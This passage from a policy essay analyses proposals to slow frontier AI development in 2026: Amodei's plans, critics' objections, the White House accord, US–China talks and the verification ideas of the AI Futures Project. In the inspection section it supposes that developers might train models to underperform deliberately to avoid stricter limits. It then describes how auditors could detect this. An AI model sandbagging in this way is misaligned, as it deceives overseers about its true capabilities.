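Some critics want AI development to slow down but don't want Amodei to control the pace. Dave Karpf believes Amodei's concern is genuine but secondary to his commercial ambitions. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf objects that the September proposals all benefited Anthropic and that the company could revise them whenever they got in its way. He wants the government to write the rules, and agrees with Lina Khan, the former head of the Federal Trade Commission, that the commission could already be much tougher.

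Karpf is particularly doubtful about evaluators working inside companies. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sit in some banks, but the law requires those supervisors and enforces this with large fines. A voluntary evaluator has no such power. Pay is another problem. The jobs Anthropic advertises often pay around $400,000. An evaluator with the same skills and a fifth of the salary would be tempted to apply there, and one who earned as much would probably depend on money from people invested in the company. Karpf is reminded of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at Enron.

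The November essay addresses part of this. Amodei now wants a law that requires evaluators and lets testers block a model. He also wants states to be free to pass tougher rules and companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness. Mowshowitz strongly supports both. Who pays the evaluators is still an awkward question, and until Congress acts, Anthropic decides for itself how long to wait.

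Companies could also answer to an international body instead of one country or alliance. The Toda Peace Institute argues that if AI is as dangerous as Amodei says, a coalition of democracies cannot govern it alone. It calls for a United Nations process on verification and a body with broader legitimacy that could certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. Countries outside the American alliance might trust such a body more, but it would take a long time to set up, and neither Washington nor Beijing has shown any sign of wanting to give it that power.

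### Whether America can slow down alone

Amodei's plan would slow AI development at home while holding China back. He wants talks with Beijing while America keeps its export controls, and he supports three chip bills that would tighten them. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that in early December he said he would back a pause only if China joined a verifiable global freeze, and warned against unilateral American delays. A week earlier he had called a pause infeasible and undesirable. He therefore seems willing for American companies to slow down somewhat without a deal, but not to stop.

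The case for the United States slowing down first is stronger if Chinese developers depend on American progress, since China might then need about a year to catch up. AI Futures Project also thinks China might follow the American example, since the Chinese government has reasons to want safe AI too. If China kept going and was about to take the lead, the United States could speed up again.

That last point depends on an American president noticing the Chinese advance in time, and published estimates of the gap already differ by several months. Restarting would also take weeks or months. A cautious government would therefore have to speed up well before China caught up, which would use up some of the year.

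Even those who favour a domestic slowdown do not expect it to make AI safe. In the AI Futures Project example that gave Gan a 75 per cent chance of disaster, good regulation in the United States alone lowers the risk to about 40 per cent while keeping America ahead. The group chose these numbers to illustrate its proposal, not as a forecast. The lower figure works out to about 1 per cent a month for each of three companies, whereas American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

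The group thinks domestic pacing could gain a year or so, and an international agreement could add years or even decades. On this view, America's lead is useful mainly because it gives the US government some time to reach an agreement while American companies are already being careful.

### What governments have agreed so far

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the president and six companies signed on 29 September, deals only with American companies. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. They promised four layers of protection for frontier models:

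1. The company monitors each model's capabilities and alignment during training and use.
2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An outside auditor checks the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees all of this.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties. Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility, while Amodei told reporters it was only a start. On 3 December the White House said the companies would form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the month (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

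Honest auditors might well have told OpenAI's board about the ignored warnings. However, the accord does not limit how fast companies make AI more capable, so a company can pass every check and keep racing, as in Gan's model.

Washington and Beijing have agreed to only limited cooperation on AI. During President Xi Jinping's visit to the United States in late September, the two governments set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are almost identical except that the American one uses the term "Super Intelligence" for AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) said the next round of the dialogue would be in November. According to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026), Trump had repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could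 threaten humanity, while Xi said it must develop under human control.

An incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's AI agents accidentally attacked a Chinese network, Washington could quickly explain that it had not ordered the attack, though Beijing might not believe it. Neither the channel nor the dialogue requires either country to slow down or admit inspectors.

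Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement after the talks included this. A spoken promise is better than nothing, but neither country's generals can be held to it.

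Britain wants to bring in more countries. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain would pursue as president of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office says it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. The compact could include the United States and China, the two countries that matter most, because both belong to the G20. It is still only a proposal, and a text mild enough for all members to sign might not slow anyone down.

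*AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's plan, is far more ambitious. It proposes that the United States and China slow AI development together, with an international agreement coming before serious domestic regulation. It also recommends making all AI research public, which would make cheating easier to spot and reduce the reward for making models more capable, since every rival would get the results. But publication would also give China the American methods that Anthropic and the White House are trying to protect, so the plan is hard to combine with their approach.

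### What inspectors would have to check

A promise to build AI safely is too vague to inspect. AI Futures Project suggests rules based on things auditors could count or measure, starting with how companies use their chips. One version would require companies to use at least 70 per cent of their compute for outside customers and 25 per cent for safety research, leaving 5 per cent for making models more capable. A simpler emergency rule would require them to use all of it for customers, which would stop the training of new frontier models.

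Auditors would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, because much work is both. The proposed solution is to make companies publish the code and results of their safety work, with a few exceptions. A company that disguised a valuable new training method as safety research would then have to reveal it to its competitors. Auditors would also need to stop developers from buying training data made by outside AI systems and from training on their customers' conversations. Training on those conversations would let developers covertly use the customers' share of compute for training.

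They could also measure the models themselves, ideally with some private tests that companies could not prepare for. A developer might train its models to do badly on purpose to avoid stricter limits. To catch this, auditors could give a model extra training on the relevant tasks to see what it can really do, and use AI to search the company's records for signs of cheating.

Compliance is easier to check inside one country, where the government can punish a company that lies and protect employees who report it. A state that wanted to cheat on an international agreement could tamper with equipment in its own data centres, so the AI Futures Project wants physical checks, such as taps on the cables that connect the chips. Chips training a large model together exchange enormous amounts of data, so a tap could help show whether a data centre was doing more than serving customers. Engineers could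 also refit data centres so that they can run finished models but not train new ones. If nobody developed these tools in advance, both countries might have to switch off most of their AI chips to reassure each other.

Inspectors can only watch the data centres they know about. The group calls compute outside the agreement "dark compute". There could be a lot of it, since Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips make up about a third of China's compute. If Beijing declared only the other two-thirds, the hidden chips could train a powerful model while every declared data centre passed inspection.

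If both countries agreed to stop using chips for research, either side could switch them all to training as soon as the agreement collapsed. *AI 2040* proposes "mutually assured compute destruction" to deal with this danger.

### Whether export controls help or hinder a deal

Anthropic argues that safety talks will go best when America has a large lead. The September dialogue is weak evidence against this, because the two governments agreed to it when Chinese models were only months behind. But it required so little of either side that it can't show whether China would accept real limits when the two countries are nearly even.

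Export controls help a deal in some ways. They give inspectors more time to notice cheating and leave fewer chips in China to count. Some tools for enforcing the controls would also be useful to inspectors. Alexander points out that location-reporting tags on chips, which safety advocates want for monitoring a future pause, would also make smuggling much harder.

US chip controls give Beijing reasons to distrust American calls for an AI slowdown. Amodei's September essay called for a slowdown and asked Washington to keep powerful chips from China. China's commerce ministry described it as "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while openly trying to widen America's lead over it. Xiao Qian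 of Tsinghua University said that Anthropic competes with China's open models.

Xiang identified a real problem, although the state-run Global Times carried these reactions and Beijing had an obvious interest in discrediting the controls. If the Chinese government accepted a slowdown on these terms, it would be agreeing to stay behind and would have to trust America not to use its lead later. Amodei can reply that American companies would slow down too, and that controls are necessary until there is a deal. That reply would be more persuasive if Washington said which controls it would lift once inspections were working.

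Smuggling makes an agreement harder to verify, because a Chinese company with illegal Nvidia chips has a strong reason to hide them from inspectors, particularly if admitting to them could lead to sanctions. An agreement would probably need an amnesty for chips already in China. Otherwise, export controls would have helped create the undeclared computing power that inspectors most needed to find.

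One possible bargain would let Chinese companies rent more American chips in return for inspections of data centres in China. Beijing might refuse, because Washington could cut off access to the rented chips at any time. If Washington offered too readily to trade away its export controls, its allies would also have less reason to enforce their own in the meantime.
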